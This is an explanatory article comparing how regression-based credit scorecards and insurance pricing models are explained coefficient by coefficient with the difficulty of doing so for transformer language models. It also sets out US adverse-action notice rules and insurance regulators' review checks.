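# Can Large Language Models Be Explained Parameter by Parameter, as Statistical Models Are?

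## What does it mean to explain a model by its parameters?

A statistical model is a formula that turns measured facts about a case into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the cost of a driver's claims next year. Fitting the formula to past cases sets the numbers in it, called parameters. Banks and insurers have long explained such models by stating how each parameter affects the estimate. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is also a formula with parameters fitted to data, but it takes in and produces text, and it has billions of parameters where a credit model may have a few dozen.

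A model's parameters are the numbers set by fitting it to data. In a regression model, a parameter that multiplies one input variable is called a coefficient. An input variable is a measured fact given to the model, such as income; machine-learning engineers call it a feature. In a neural network, such as a language model, most parameters are weights, the entries in large grids of numbers called matrices. A hyperparameter is a choice that people make before fitting starts, such as the number of layers in a neural network or how heavily to penalise large coefficients.

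Businesses use the word "parameter" loosely. A lender who talks about "the parameters of our credit decision" usually means inputs such as income, debts and payment history. Chatbot suppliers also use the word for settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next word is. TechTarget's *AI parameters*, a guide for business readers, gives "features" as another name for parameters, but a few paragraphs later correctly warns that a parameter is not a feature. Income is a feature that varies between applicants, while the coefficient on income is a parameter that the model applies to all of them.

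### What a coefficient tells

A linear regression with two input variables has the form

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where ŷ is the estimate, x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, b₁ and b₂ are their coefficients, and b₀ is the intercept, the estimate when both inputs are zero. Suppose that an insurer estimates a driver's yearly claims cost in euros from the distance driven (x₁, in thousands of kilometres) and the number of claims in the past five years (x₂), and that fitting gives b₀ = 150, b₁ = 12 and b₂ = 40. A driver with 10,000 kilometres and one past claim gets an estimate of 150 + 120 + 40 = 310 euros. Another thousand kilometres makes it 322. For a driver with 30,000 kilometres and four past claims the estimate is 670, and another thousand kilometres makes it 682. The step is 12 euros both times, and the algebra shows that it has to be:

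[b₀ + b₁(x₁ + 1) + b₂x₂] − [b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂] = b₁

Everything that involves x₂ cancels, so "each extra thousand kilometres adds 12 euros" is true of every driver the model scores, and it fully describes what b₁ does. This depends on the formula being additive. If the modeller adds a term that multiplies distance by past claims, the effect of an extra kilometre varies with the driver's record, and no single coefficient gives it.

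The sentence is also only about the formula, but people easily mistake it for a claim about driving. Lipton (2016) cautions in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the weights of a linear model can seem intuitive but be fragile. In his example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. The likely reason is that if frail people get vaccinated more often and also fall ill more often, a model without a variable for frailty will attribute part of frailty's effect to vaccination. The coefficient then correctly describes how the model uses the vaccination entry, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it for the effect of the vaccine.

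Lipton also describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The data contained that pattern because hospitals treated asthmatics more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have denied asthmatics the treatment that produced the pattern. Explaining a model by its parameters can reveal such a rule, but a doctor has to recognize what is wrong with it.

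### Chances instead of amounts

Lenders mostly want a probability, and a straight-line formula serves badly there, since it can produce values below zero or above one. Logistic regression keeps the additive formula and changes what stands on the left:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here p is the probability of the event, such as the borrower defaulting. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds, and its natural logarithm is the log-odds. A one-unit rise in x₁ adds b₁ to the log-odds, and so multiplies the odds by e to the power b₁, whatever the other inputs are.

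The effect is no longer constant when measured in probabilities. If the coefficient on the number of recent late payments is 0.7, one more late payment roughly doubles the odds of default. That raises a 2% chance of default to about 3.9%, but a 50% chance to about 67%, so an explanation of the coefficient has to mention the scale. Lenders have long dealt with this complication with the help of scorecards, which present the regression as a table of points. In a 2011 technical report cited by Lipton, the American credit-score company FICO said that it trains its credit models by logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason for the choice.

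### One model, one case

A list of coefficients is a global explanation because it describes how the model treats everybody. A customer with a high premium wants a local explanation, an account of a single output. In a regression, we can get one by multiplying each coefficient by the difference between the customer and some point of comparison. The driver whose estimate was 670 euros can be compared with an average driver with, say, 12,000 kilometres and half a past claim, whose estimate is 314. Distance accounts for 18 × 12 = 216 euros of the difference and past claims for 3.5 × 40 = 140, which together make up the full 356. Somebody has to choose the point of comparison, and a different choice would change the split, but for any given choice the coefficients allow only one split.

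Explaining a regression by its parameters also accurately describes how the model produced its output, because the numbers in the explanation are the numbers in the calculation, unless someone misstates them to the customer. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes this accuracy from whether the audience can understand the explanation. People may understand an explanation that misdescribes how the system works. The report also treats the correctness of the decision as a separate question, since a system can decide wrongly and still come with an accurate explanation of how it did so.

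### Explainable to whom, and in what sense

Official bodies agree that models should be "explainable", but *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, finds no common definition of the term. The US regulatory agencies define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The OECD says that people affected by an outcome should get easy-to-understand information about how it came about. A table of coefficients would satisfy the US definition on its own, but it would do little for a borrower who was refused a loan unless someone explained it in words.

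"Interpretability" has two established meanings that are nearly opposite. IBM, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report, uses interpretability to mean understanding a model's inner workings and explainability to mean giving reasons for its output. A paper on AI explainability by two American financial-industry bodies makes a similar distinction, according to a summary in *AI Explainability*, by the accounting firm Wolf & Company. By contrast, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, uses explainability for the mechanisms of a system's operation and interpretability for the meaning of its output in light of the system's purpose. A bank that promises its supervisor an "interpretable" model is therefore promising different things depending on which document the supervisor uses.

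The US Treasury's February 2026 press release, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, lists inconsistent terminology among the things that have made AI in finance hard to govern and oversee, and announces a shared lexicon as a remedy. Until such a vocabulary is widely used, it is safer to ask in plain words whether someone wants to know how the model works or why it produced a particular output.

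Explaining a model by its parameters means explaining its internal workings part by part. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. He distinguishes decomposability from simulatability, which a model has if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and from algorithmic transparency, which concerns the fitting procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that fitting arrives at a single solution, but no such guarantee exists for deep neural networks. Researchers still classify models this way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, adopts the same three dimensions, though it describes interpretability as a concept that remains ill-defined.

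Given this distinction, size alone does not explain why language models are different. Regressions also lose simulatability when they are large enough, and Lipton points out that a linear model with enough variables can be less transparent in this sense than a compact neural network. But a regression with a million named inputs would still be decomposable, because anyone could pick out any coefficient, look up its variable and state its effect exactly, even though nobody could hold the whole model in mind.

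### What a language model computes

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes a whole stretch of text at once.

1. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A hundred tokens make about 75 English words, by the estimate in TechTarget.
2. Each token is exchanged for a vector, a list of numbers that often runs into the thousands. The vectors come from a table whose entries are themselves parameters.
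3. An attention layer lets information pass between positions in the text. It multiplies every vector by several weight matrices, compares the results to determine how much each earlier token should count for the present one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture to the present token's vector.
4. A feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (setting negative numbers to zero is the classic choice), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the vector.
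5. The model repeats the third and fourth steps, often dozens of times, with a fresh set of weights each time.
6. A last matrix turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next.

The numbers a model computes between its input and its output are called activations. They differ with every text, while the weights stay fixed after training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

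The last step is worth a closer look, because it is a logistic regression in all but name. If sᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … )

with one term in the sum for each token in the vocabulary. It follows that ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = sᵢ − sⱼ, so a difference between two scores plays the part that the log-odds play in a credit model. Each score is in turn a weighted sum,

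sᵢ = wᵢ₁h₁ + wᵢ₂h₂ + … + wᵢₙhₙ

in which the w's are weights and the h's are the numbers in the final vector. Formally every w is a coefficient: raise h₁ by one, hold the rest still, and the score rises by wᵢ₁.

In the insurer's formula, x₁ was distance driven, but h₁ is an activation that all the layers below have computed from the entire text. It may be 2.1 after a paragraph about mortgages and −0.4 after a recipe, and nobody has defined what it measures. "This weight adds 0.3 to the score for each unit of h₁" is as exact as "each thousand kilometres adds 12 euros", but it explains nothing because we don't know what a unit of h₁ means. Weights in the last layer are still the easiest to interpret, since a weight further down affects the output only through all the layers above it.

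### Parameter, input, concept

A regression is readable because each parameter belongs to one input variable, and each variable represents one named concept. For example, b₁ multiplies only distance driven. John Blankenbaker, a data scientist quoted by TechTarget, gives a similar example from cost accounting, where the coefficient for labour hours might be the hourly cost of labour. He says that a parameter in a language model amplifies or dampens its input in one tiny part of a giant computation, and on its own doesn't show what the network does.

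Both links fail in a language model. A weight in a feed-forward layer multiplies the number at its position for every token of every text, so it doesn't correspond to any particular input. And a token seldom corresponds to a concept. Suppose a loan applicant writes "I fell behind twice last year but have caught up since." A credit model would have a variable for late payments, with the value 2. The language model has a dozen or so tokens, none of which means "late payment", so any representation of that idea has to come from combining them. Lipton's decomposability requires each input to be interpretable on its own, and a single token such as "behind" hardly is.

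In a regression, b₁ describes both what the parameter does and what its input does, but in a language model these are separate questions. An analyst can delete the applicant's sentence and run the model again to see whether the assessment changes, which shows something about the input but nothing about any weight. The analyst can also set one weight to zero and measure how the outputs shift over a thousand texts, but this doesn't show which of the applicant's words counted against the loan.

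## How do lenders and insurers explain a model coefficient by coefficient?

Lenders that score applicants with logistic regression usually give loan officers and auditors a scorecard rather than the regression itself. The scorecard assigns points to each range of each input variable, and an applicant who scores too low gets a short list of reasons. Both the points and the reasons can be calculated from the coefficients in a page of arithmetic. Insurers do much the same with percentages instead of points.

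### Building a scorecard

A higher score conventionally means a safer borrower, so the odds behind a scorecard are usually the odds of repayment, not of default.

The lender starts with past loans whose outcomes it knows and divides every input variable into ranges, called bins. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), which describes the usual workflow, binning makes a variable more stable over time and easier to interpret, and missing values typically get their own bin. Analysts choose the boundaries by hand or use software to find them. The boundaries are part of the model, as *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out, so the lender has to store them and apply them to every new applicant.

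Each bin then gets a number called its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln( share of all repaid loans in the bin / share of all defaulted loans in the bin )

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 old loans, of which borrowers repaid 9,500 and defaulted on 500. One input to the lender's model is card utilisation, the percentage of the credit limit that the borrower has used.

| Card utilisation | Repaid | Defaulted | Share of repaid | Share of defaulted | Weight of evidence |
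|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29% | 5,700 | 150 | 60% | 30% | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| 30–69% | 2,850 | 150 | 30% | 30% | ln 1 = 0 |
| 70% or more | 950 | 200 | 10% | 40% | ln 0.25 = −1.39 |

A weight of zero means that a bin has the same risk as the whole population, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes. Here the middle bin has a weight of zero because its default rate is 5%, the same as for the full set of loans. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) also puts the repaid loans in the numerator of the ratio. Some modellers put the defaults there instead, which flips every sign, so readers have to check which convention a scorecard uses.

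The logarithm puts the bins on the scale that logistic regression uses. In the full set of loans, the odds of repayment are 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is 2.94. In the highest bin, the odds are 950 to 200, with a logarithm of 1.56. The difference is −1.39, which is that bin's weight of evidence. A logistic regression with this one input would therefore have a coefficient of 1. With several inputs, the coefficients usually come out below 1, because the inputs overlap and the regression adjusts for the information they share.

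Lenders also use the weights to decide which inputs to keep. They often calculate an input's information value, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes as a gauge of its predictive ability. For each bin, the analyst subtracts the bin's share of all defaulted loans from its share of all repaid loans and multiplies the difference by the bin's weight of evidence. The information value is the sum of these results. For utilisation, the bins contribute about 0.21, 0 and 0.42, which total 0.62 when added before rounding.

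Once the analyst has fitted the regression, it gives every applicant a log-odds figure such as 1.05, which is awkward to work with. The lender converts it into points with

score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment)

and sets the two constants by making two choices. It decides how many points should double the odds, say 20, and which score should stand for some reference odds, say 600 for odds of 30 to 1. Doubling the odds adds ln 2 to the log-odds, so the factor has to be 20 / ln 2 = 28.85. The offset is then 600 − 28.85 × ln 30 = 501.9.

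These choices are a matter of convention. The documentation of toad, a software package for building scorecards, uses the same 20 points but places 600 at odds of 50 to 1, which gives an offset of 487.1. A borrower with the same odds would score almost 15 points lower on that scale.

Each bin's points equal factor × coefficient × weight of evidence. If the fitted coefficient for utilisation is 0.8, the three bins are worth +16, 0 and −32 points. Lenders often spread the remaining constant (the offset, plus the factor times the intercept) evenly over the inputs, so the table has few or no negative entries. An auditor can then recompute any applicant's score by hand.

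All this relies on each unit of log-odds being worth the same number of points. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) describes this straight-line conversion as a common method, but proposes a third-order polynomial for matching a new score to the range and odds of an existing one. With such a curve, the same change in log-odds would be worth more points at some scores than at others, so a single number of points per late payment would no longer be exact.

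### From a score to a reason

To keep the coefficients in view, take a smaller model that uses three inputs without binning them:

ln(odds of repayment) = 3.7 − 0.02 × utilisation − 0.6 × late payments + 0.05 × account age

Utilisation is in percentage points and account age in years. An applicant has used 80% of her card limit, made two late payments and held her account for three years. Her log-odds are 3.7 − 1.6 − 1.2 + 0.15 = 1.05, which means odds of about 2.9 to 1 and a score of 532. The lender requires at least 575, so it refuses her, and US law then entitles her to the main reasons for the refusal.

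To find them, the lender compares her with somebody else, as in the earlier driver example. It then multiplies each input's share of the difference in log-odds by the factor to convert it to points. On average, this lender's applicants have used 40% of their limit, have 0.5 late payments and have an account that is eight years old. The best values the lender sees are 0%, no late payments and 25 years.

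| Input | Applicant | Average | Points lost against average | Best | Points lost against best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 80% | 40% | 23.1 | 0% | 46.2 |
| Late payments | 2 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| Account age | 3 years | 8 years | 7.2 | 25 years | 31.7 |

Her late payments are the main reason for the refusal when she is compared with the average applicant, but her card utilisation is the main reason when she is compared with a perfect applicant, who has the best value on every factor. Both columns describe the same applicant with the same coefficients and score, and both add up correctly, the first to the 56 points between her and the average applicant and the second to the 113 points between her and the perfect one.

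The columns differ because measuring from the best values gives more weight to inputs with a long range. Very few people have held an account for 25 years, but measuring from there makes a young account look almost as damaging as two late payments. An average baseline keeps the comparison closer to ordinary applicants, but it also hides common weaknesses, because an applicant with average utilisation loses nothing for it even when the average is high.

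The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the US rule on such notices. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, allows a lender to measure each factor from the average for all applicants, or from the average for those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method. A lender that measured from the best values would therefore have to show that its results met this condition.

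Even the two named methods can rank the factors differently. Suppose applicants who barely pass average 45% utilisation, 0.9 late payments and an account age of six years. Compared with them, the refused applicant loses 20.2 points on utilisation, 19.0 on late payments and 4.3 on account age, so utilisation ranks first again.

With only three inputs, the applicant would probably see all three reasons whichever baseline was used. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. A real scorecard may have a dozen inputs, so the choice of baseline can determine whether an input is listed. This applicant loses 7 points for account age by one method and 32 by another.

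She also can't tell from the ranked list of reasons how to get the loan, though a lender could easily work that out from the coefficients. If both late payments were removed from her record, she would gain 34.6 points but still fail with 567. Cutting her utilisation to 5% would get her just over the pass mark.

An applicant can also be compared with people who resemble them in every other respect. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) develops this idea with an example. Applicants whose other credit characteristics are the same have a 10% chance of default, and information about one applicant's revolving credit, such as card balances, raises the figure to 20%. The odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, whose logarithm is 0.81, which would lower the score by 23.4 points on the scale used above. High utilisation counts for less if most people with late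 payments and young accounts also have it, because it adds little to what the lender already knew. According to the paper, the comparison doesn't specify an applicant who would pass, or describe what would happen if someone changed their balance.

### The insurer's version

Most models behind US car and home insurance prices are generalised linear models, according to NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators. A generalised linear model keeps the weighted sum of a regression but lets the modeller choose what the sum predicts. Logistic regression belongs to this family. For prices, insurers usually let the sum predict the logarithm of the expected cost:

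ln(expected cost) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Exponentiating both sides turns the sum into a product. *Comparison of offset and ratio weighted regressions in tweedie models* (2025) writes the premium as a basic premium, the same for every contract, multiplied by one factor for each characteristic. Actuaries call these factors relativities.

Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, work through a model of the average size of a car insurance claim. The intercept is 5.8, the coefficient on the driver's age is 0.1 per year, and the coefficient for married drivers is −0.15. For a married driver of 25 the model gives

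e^5.8 × e^(0.1 × 25) × e^(−0.15) = 330.30 × 12.182 × 0.861 = 3,464 dollars

In the insurer's model, being married lowers the expected size of a claim by 14%, and each year of age raises it by 10.5%, whatever the other inputs are. The insurer multiplies the expected size by an estimate of how often similar drivers claim to get the expected cost behind the price.

The age coefficient is easy to read but would be a poor guide to real drivers. It raises the expected claim by the same percentage for every year of age, so a 35-year-old unmarried driver already has an expected claim of $10,938. Goldburd and colleagues use the numbers only to show the arithmetic. They point out elsewhere that the cost of insuring a driver is typically highest for teenagers, declines through the twenties and thirties, and rises again in old age. A single coefficient can't follow that pattern, so the insurer has to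 divide age into bins or fit a curve, and the explanation of age becomes a table or a graph.

Insurers have practical reasons to multiply factors instead of adding them. Goldburd and colleagues find it odd to add $500 for a traffic violation whether the base premium is $1,000 or $10,000, and think a 10% surcharge makes more sense. Multiplying positive factors also can't produce a negative premium.

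Because the factors multiply, a customer's bill doesn't divide neatly into a dollar amount for each one. The amount marriage saves the 25-year-old depends on which factor we apply first. If we apply the age factor first, marriage takes about 559 dollars off an expected claim of 4,024. If we apply marriage first, it takes 46 dollars off the base of 330, and the age factor then multiplies a smaller number. Both calculations end at 3,464. Shapley values, which come up later, handle this by averaging over the possible orders. Insurers mostly avoid the problem by quoting percentages.

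If the modeller enters the logarithm of the amount of insurance, the coefficient becomes an exponent on that amount. In an example from Goldburd and colleagues, the coefficient is 0.62, so doubling the cover from $100,000 to $200,000 multiplies the expected cost by 2^0.62 = 1.54. *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (2020) warns, under the heading "Not All Linear Models are Interpretable", that a model gets harder to reason about as modellers add predictors, transformations and interactions.

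Readable coefficients also make some problems easy to find without a special technique. *When stakes are high* (2020) presents a claims model in which the coefficient for female policyholders is 0.54. Because e^0.54 = 1.72, the model predicts 72% more claims for women than for otherwise identical men. According to the paper, EU rules have barred insurers from using gender as a rating factor in commercial tariffs since 2012.

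The premium a customer pays may still differ from the one the model indicates. Insurers often adjust the indicated relativities before putting them in the tariff, and the NAIC white paper tells regulators to compare the indicated and adjusted values and ask for the reasoning behind every significant difference. Explaining the coefficient alone would leave out any such adjustment.

### What reviewers check

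The white paper's appendix lists what a state regulator may want to know about a generalised linear model, and assigns each item a level from 1 (needed to begin a review) to 4 (for serious and unresolved concerns).

A reviewer can look at the sign of each coefficient and ask the company why an increase in that variable should raise or lower the predicted cost. The explanation should go beyond correlation, though according to the white paper, proof of causation is neither practical nor expected. If the company has no rational explanation, the variable may deserve greater scrutiny. This item is only at level 3, so many reviews may not reach it.

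Insurers contested this demand. *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, from NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurance companies, objected that a draft of the white paper had no basis in law for directing regulators to require insurers to show that every rating factor is causal or intuitive. The practical issue is whether an insurer may set prices using a statistically sound pattern that nobody can explain.

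The size of a coefficient is harder to judge by intuition. One check compares the model's relativity with the one-way relativity, which is the average cost of people with the characteristic divided by the average cost of people without it. If the one-way relativity is 1.5 and the model's is 1.25, other inputs in the model plausibly account for part of the difference in cost. If the one-way relativity is 0.7 and the model's is 1.25, people with the characteristic cost less on average, but the coefficient raises their price. That can be correct, but according to the white paper, a regulator may question whether the characteristic is negatively correlated with other determinants of risk.

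The standard error describes how much the coefficient would vary if the insurer could collect the same kind of data repeatedly, with new random outcomes each time. Goldburd and colleagues give the example of a coefficient of 0.48 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.79. Under a log link, the customer would see only a 62% surcharge, but the data are also compatible with anything from 19% to 120%.

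Reviewers usually question a p-value above 5%. The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least as large as the estimated one by chance if the true coefficient is zero. But if a company tests 1,000 similar variables and keeps the one with a p-value of 0.001, then according to the white paper the evidence is far weaker than if the company had tested only that variable. Among 1,000 useless variables, an average of one would have a p-value that low by chance.

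A generalised linear model also gives full weight to thin data. Goldburd and colleagues imagine a model of claim size with territory as its only input, where the smallest territory has had eight claims. The model will predict the average of those eight claims for every future claim there. The actuary can see from the large standard error that the estimate is uncertain, but the model doesn't adjust the estimate to account for this.

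Finally, reviewers ask how the company tested the model's stability over time. A winter storm in the third of five years can distort both the data used to fit the model and the data used to check it. Old patterns may also stop holding. According to the white paper, a change may reflect a real shift in claims rather than a fault in the model. New car technology, for example, can make claims less frequent.

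These checks depend heavily on the type of model. The NAIC's (2025) draft manual for staff who help states review models included a checklist of required information only for generalised linear models. Checklists for other types were still to be added.

### Inputs that overlap

Regression is useful partly because it can separate the effects of correlated inputs. For example, young drivers may also own older cars, and an insurer that relied on a simple comparison of averages would charge them twice for the same risk. Goldburd and colleagues regard this separation as a primary strength of generalised linear models, as long as the correlation is moderate.

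When two inputs carry almost the same information, the regression has little basis for dividing the effect between them. Suppose the lender from the earlier example adds utilisation of the applicant's main card to its model. For most people this nearly equals overall utilisation. The data can establish little beyond the sum of the two coefficients, which should be about −0.02. The following models all give an applicant the same score if the two utilisation figures are equal.

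| Model | Coefficient on overall utilisation | Coefficient on main-card utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02 | 0 |
| B | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| C | −0.05 | +0.03 |

When the refused applicant's losses are measured from the best values, utilisation still ranks first in model A, at 46.2 points. Model B splits this into two losses of 23.1 points, so late payments rank first at 34.6 and account age second at 31.7. Utilisation matters as much to her score as before, but the lender has entered it twice. The problem is worse in model C, where one measure of utilisation lowers her score by 115 points and the other raises it by 69.

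One remedy is to group related inputs before ranking the reasons, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* calculates evidence for blocks of inputs. The grouped loss is 46.2 points in all three models. But somebody has to decide which inputs belong together, and that choice also affects the reasons applicants receive.

Actuaries check for overlap between inputs with a table of correlations, or with the variance inflation factor, which measures how much the overlap has increased the squared standard error of a coefficient. A common rule of thumb treats values above 10 as high. At 10, the standard error is about 3.2 times what it would be without the overlap. Goldburd and colleagues describe two remedies. The modeller can drop all but one of the overlapping inputs, but may lose some information that only the others contained. Or the modeller can combine them into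 new variables that barely correlate, for instance by principal components analysis. This gives stable coefficients, but each one now belongs to a mixture of inputs that may be hard to describe in plain words.

An analyst building a scorecard would reject model C after checking the signs of its coefficients, but that check wouldn't help the analyst choose between A and B. Weight of evidence already orders the bins by default rate, so the analyst only has to check the sign of one coefficient per input, as *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* explains. With the wrong sign, the bin with the most defaults would get the most points. *A Vertical Federated Learning Method for Interpretable Scorecard* (2020) treats a wrong sign as a failure of interpretability. Model builders commonly deal with it by hand or with rules for adding and removing variables.

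### Coefficients that look like causes

A table of coefficients makes it easy to read every row in the same way. Epidemiologists call the resulting error the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table in which medical papers often list their adjusted results. Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the term in 2013. According to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, they objected to presenting all of a model's coefficients side by side and interpreting each as the independent effect of its variable.

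But a researcher chooses the other variables in a model, the control variables, to isolate the effect of one exposure. *Reflection on modern methods* uses the example of chemotherapy and blood clots in the veins. If the researchers have chosen their control variables well, the coefficient on chemotherapy estimates its total effect on the risk of a clot. The coefficients on the control variables generally don't estimate those variables' total effects, and estimating those effects would usually take a different model for each variable. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* says the coefficients on control variables aren't worth reporting in a study of this kind.

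Suppose that an extra 10,000 euros of annual income directly adds 0.1 to a borrower's log-odds of repayment, and also lets the borrower reduce card utilisation by 10 percentage points, which adds another 0.2. The total effect of the income is 0.3. In a credit model that includes utilisation, the coefficient on income will be only 0.1, because the regression compares people with different incomes and the same utilisation. Utilisation is a mediator, a variable through which income has part of its effect. Leaving it out would raise the coefficient to 0.3. A coefficient table from the model that includes utilisation would therefore make income look much less important than it is.

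Researchers estimating the effect of an exposure on an outcome should adjust for confounders, which are variables that influence both. Adjusting for a collider, a variable that both the exposure and the outcome influence, can create an association where no effect exists. A credit model contains dozens of such relations, and its builders chose the inputs to predict defaults, not to estimate the effect of any particular input.

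This doesn't matter much for scoring, because a reason code only has to state which inputs lowered the score, and the coefficients identify those inputs correctly. It matters when somebody acts on the coefficient. If the applicant owes 4,000 euros on a card with a limit of 5,000 and the bank doubles the limit, her utilisation drops from 80% to 40% and her score rises by 23.1 points, as the coefficient implies. But she still owes 4,000 euros, and there is no reason to think she has become a safer borrower.

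### Equally good models with different variables

Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess showed in *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach* (2017) that a model's accuracy can depend little on its particular set of coefficients. They predicted house values from about 150 variables in the American Housing Survey, using the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the size of coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. They divided the data at random into ten parts of roughly 5,000 homes and fitted a model to each.

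The ten models predicted about equally well but used noticeably different variables. Many features of a house are correlated, so a model can often replace one of them with a combination of others with little loss of accuracy. A variable with a coefficient of zero may therefore be strongly related to house values but unnecessary once the model includes the others.

In credit, this means two lenders with equally accurate scorecards could refuse the same person for different reasons, and both could give their reasons truthfully. Ordinary standard errors wouldn't reveal this possibility, because they take the selected variables as given and describe only the uncertainty about their coefficients. A reviewer would have to see the alternatives. The NAIC white paper's items for review include a list of variables the company considered and rejected, but it is at level 4, which is for reviewers with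 serious concerns.

This weakens a common argument for simple models, that their coefficients reveal what drives the outcome.

### Seeing a flaw and correcting it

Defenders of readable models can accept all of this and reply that people can fix the flaws they can see. Their favourite example is the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, which Lipton also discusses. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, a neural network ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to use the network on patients, because a separate model made of readable rules had learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk. They suspected that the network had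 learned this too, perhaps along with other patterns that nobody had noticed.

In a regression, the same pattern appears as a negative coefficient on asthma, which the modeller can set to zero or to a positive value that doctors consider safe. Caruana and colleagues argued the same for a more flexible kind of additive model, in which experts can inspect and edit each input's contribution.

Deleting the asthma variable and refitting the regression may not remove the dangerous pattern, because other inputs that go with asthma, such as a record of wheezing, may take over part of its coefficient. The pattern would then be harder to notice. The modeller can avoid this by changing the asthma coefficient by hand and leaving the others alone. The model will no longer be the best fit to the data, and it may well be less accurate on past patients, but the change is still justified because the past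 outcomes of patients with asthma reflect the extra treatment they received.

The reply also depends on someone noticing the flaw. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this assumption in experiments with about 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that had either two inputs or eight. Some saw the coefficients, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. The researchers measured how well participants could predict the model's output, how far their own price estimates were from it, and whether they corrected its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

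Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were better at predicting what it would do. However, they didn't follow its predictions more closely, and seeing coefficients made people worse at detecting and correcting the large mistakes. The researchers suspect information overload, since people who were busy with the numbers may have paid less attention to the unusual apartments.

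Coefficients may still help experts. The participants in the experiments were members of the public judging a series of apartments, whereas a bank's model validators or an insurance regulator know the field and can spend weeks on a model. They can also go through the inputs one by one and ask why each should raise or lower the risk, rather than rely on noticing something odd. A reviewer who does this will eventually get to asthma and find it hard to accept that it protects people from dying of pneumonia. The experiments suggest that the list of questions matters more than seeing the coefficients. But asking about direction only reveals coefficients with a surprising sign. If treatment had hidden only half of asthma's danger, the coefficient would have been positive but too small, and a doctor checking the signs would have had no reason to object.

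## What do regulators require a firm to explain?

A refused borrower, a bank examiner and an insurance regulator can all demand an explanation of the same model, but the law entitles them to different things. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors holds as a principle, in guidance summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that auditors and supervisors need more comprehensive technical information than policyholders do. A firm could explain a model's parameters, the input data it used, or the reasons for one decision. Customers mostly have a right to the last of these, while supervisors can ask for much more.

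### What a refused borrower in the US receives

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, also requires lenders to explain refusals. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to receive them.

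The applicant in the earlier example scored 532 points when the lender required 575. Under Regulation B, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, the lender can't simply tell her that she missed the pass mark or didn't meet its internal standards. "Late payments" and "card utilisation" would be sufficient reasons. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. In the commentary's example, a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. So she has no right to learn the sign or size of a coefficient.

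The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. If that was a principal reason, the lender must list it and can't replace it with "income" to sound more sensible.

Many lenders combine a score with a loan officer's judgement. The reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If her score falls in a grey band and an officer refuses her after a review, the notice must give reasons from both stages, and the officer's reasons must relate to what the officer actually reviewed in her file. If the lender refuses everyone with a past bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy as a reason.

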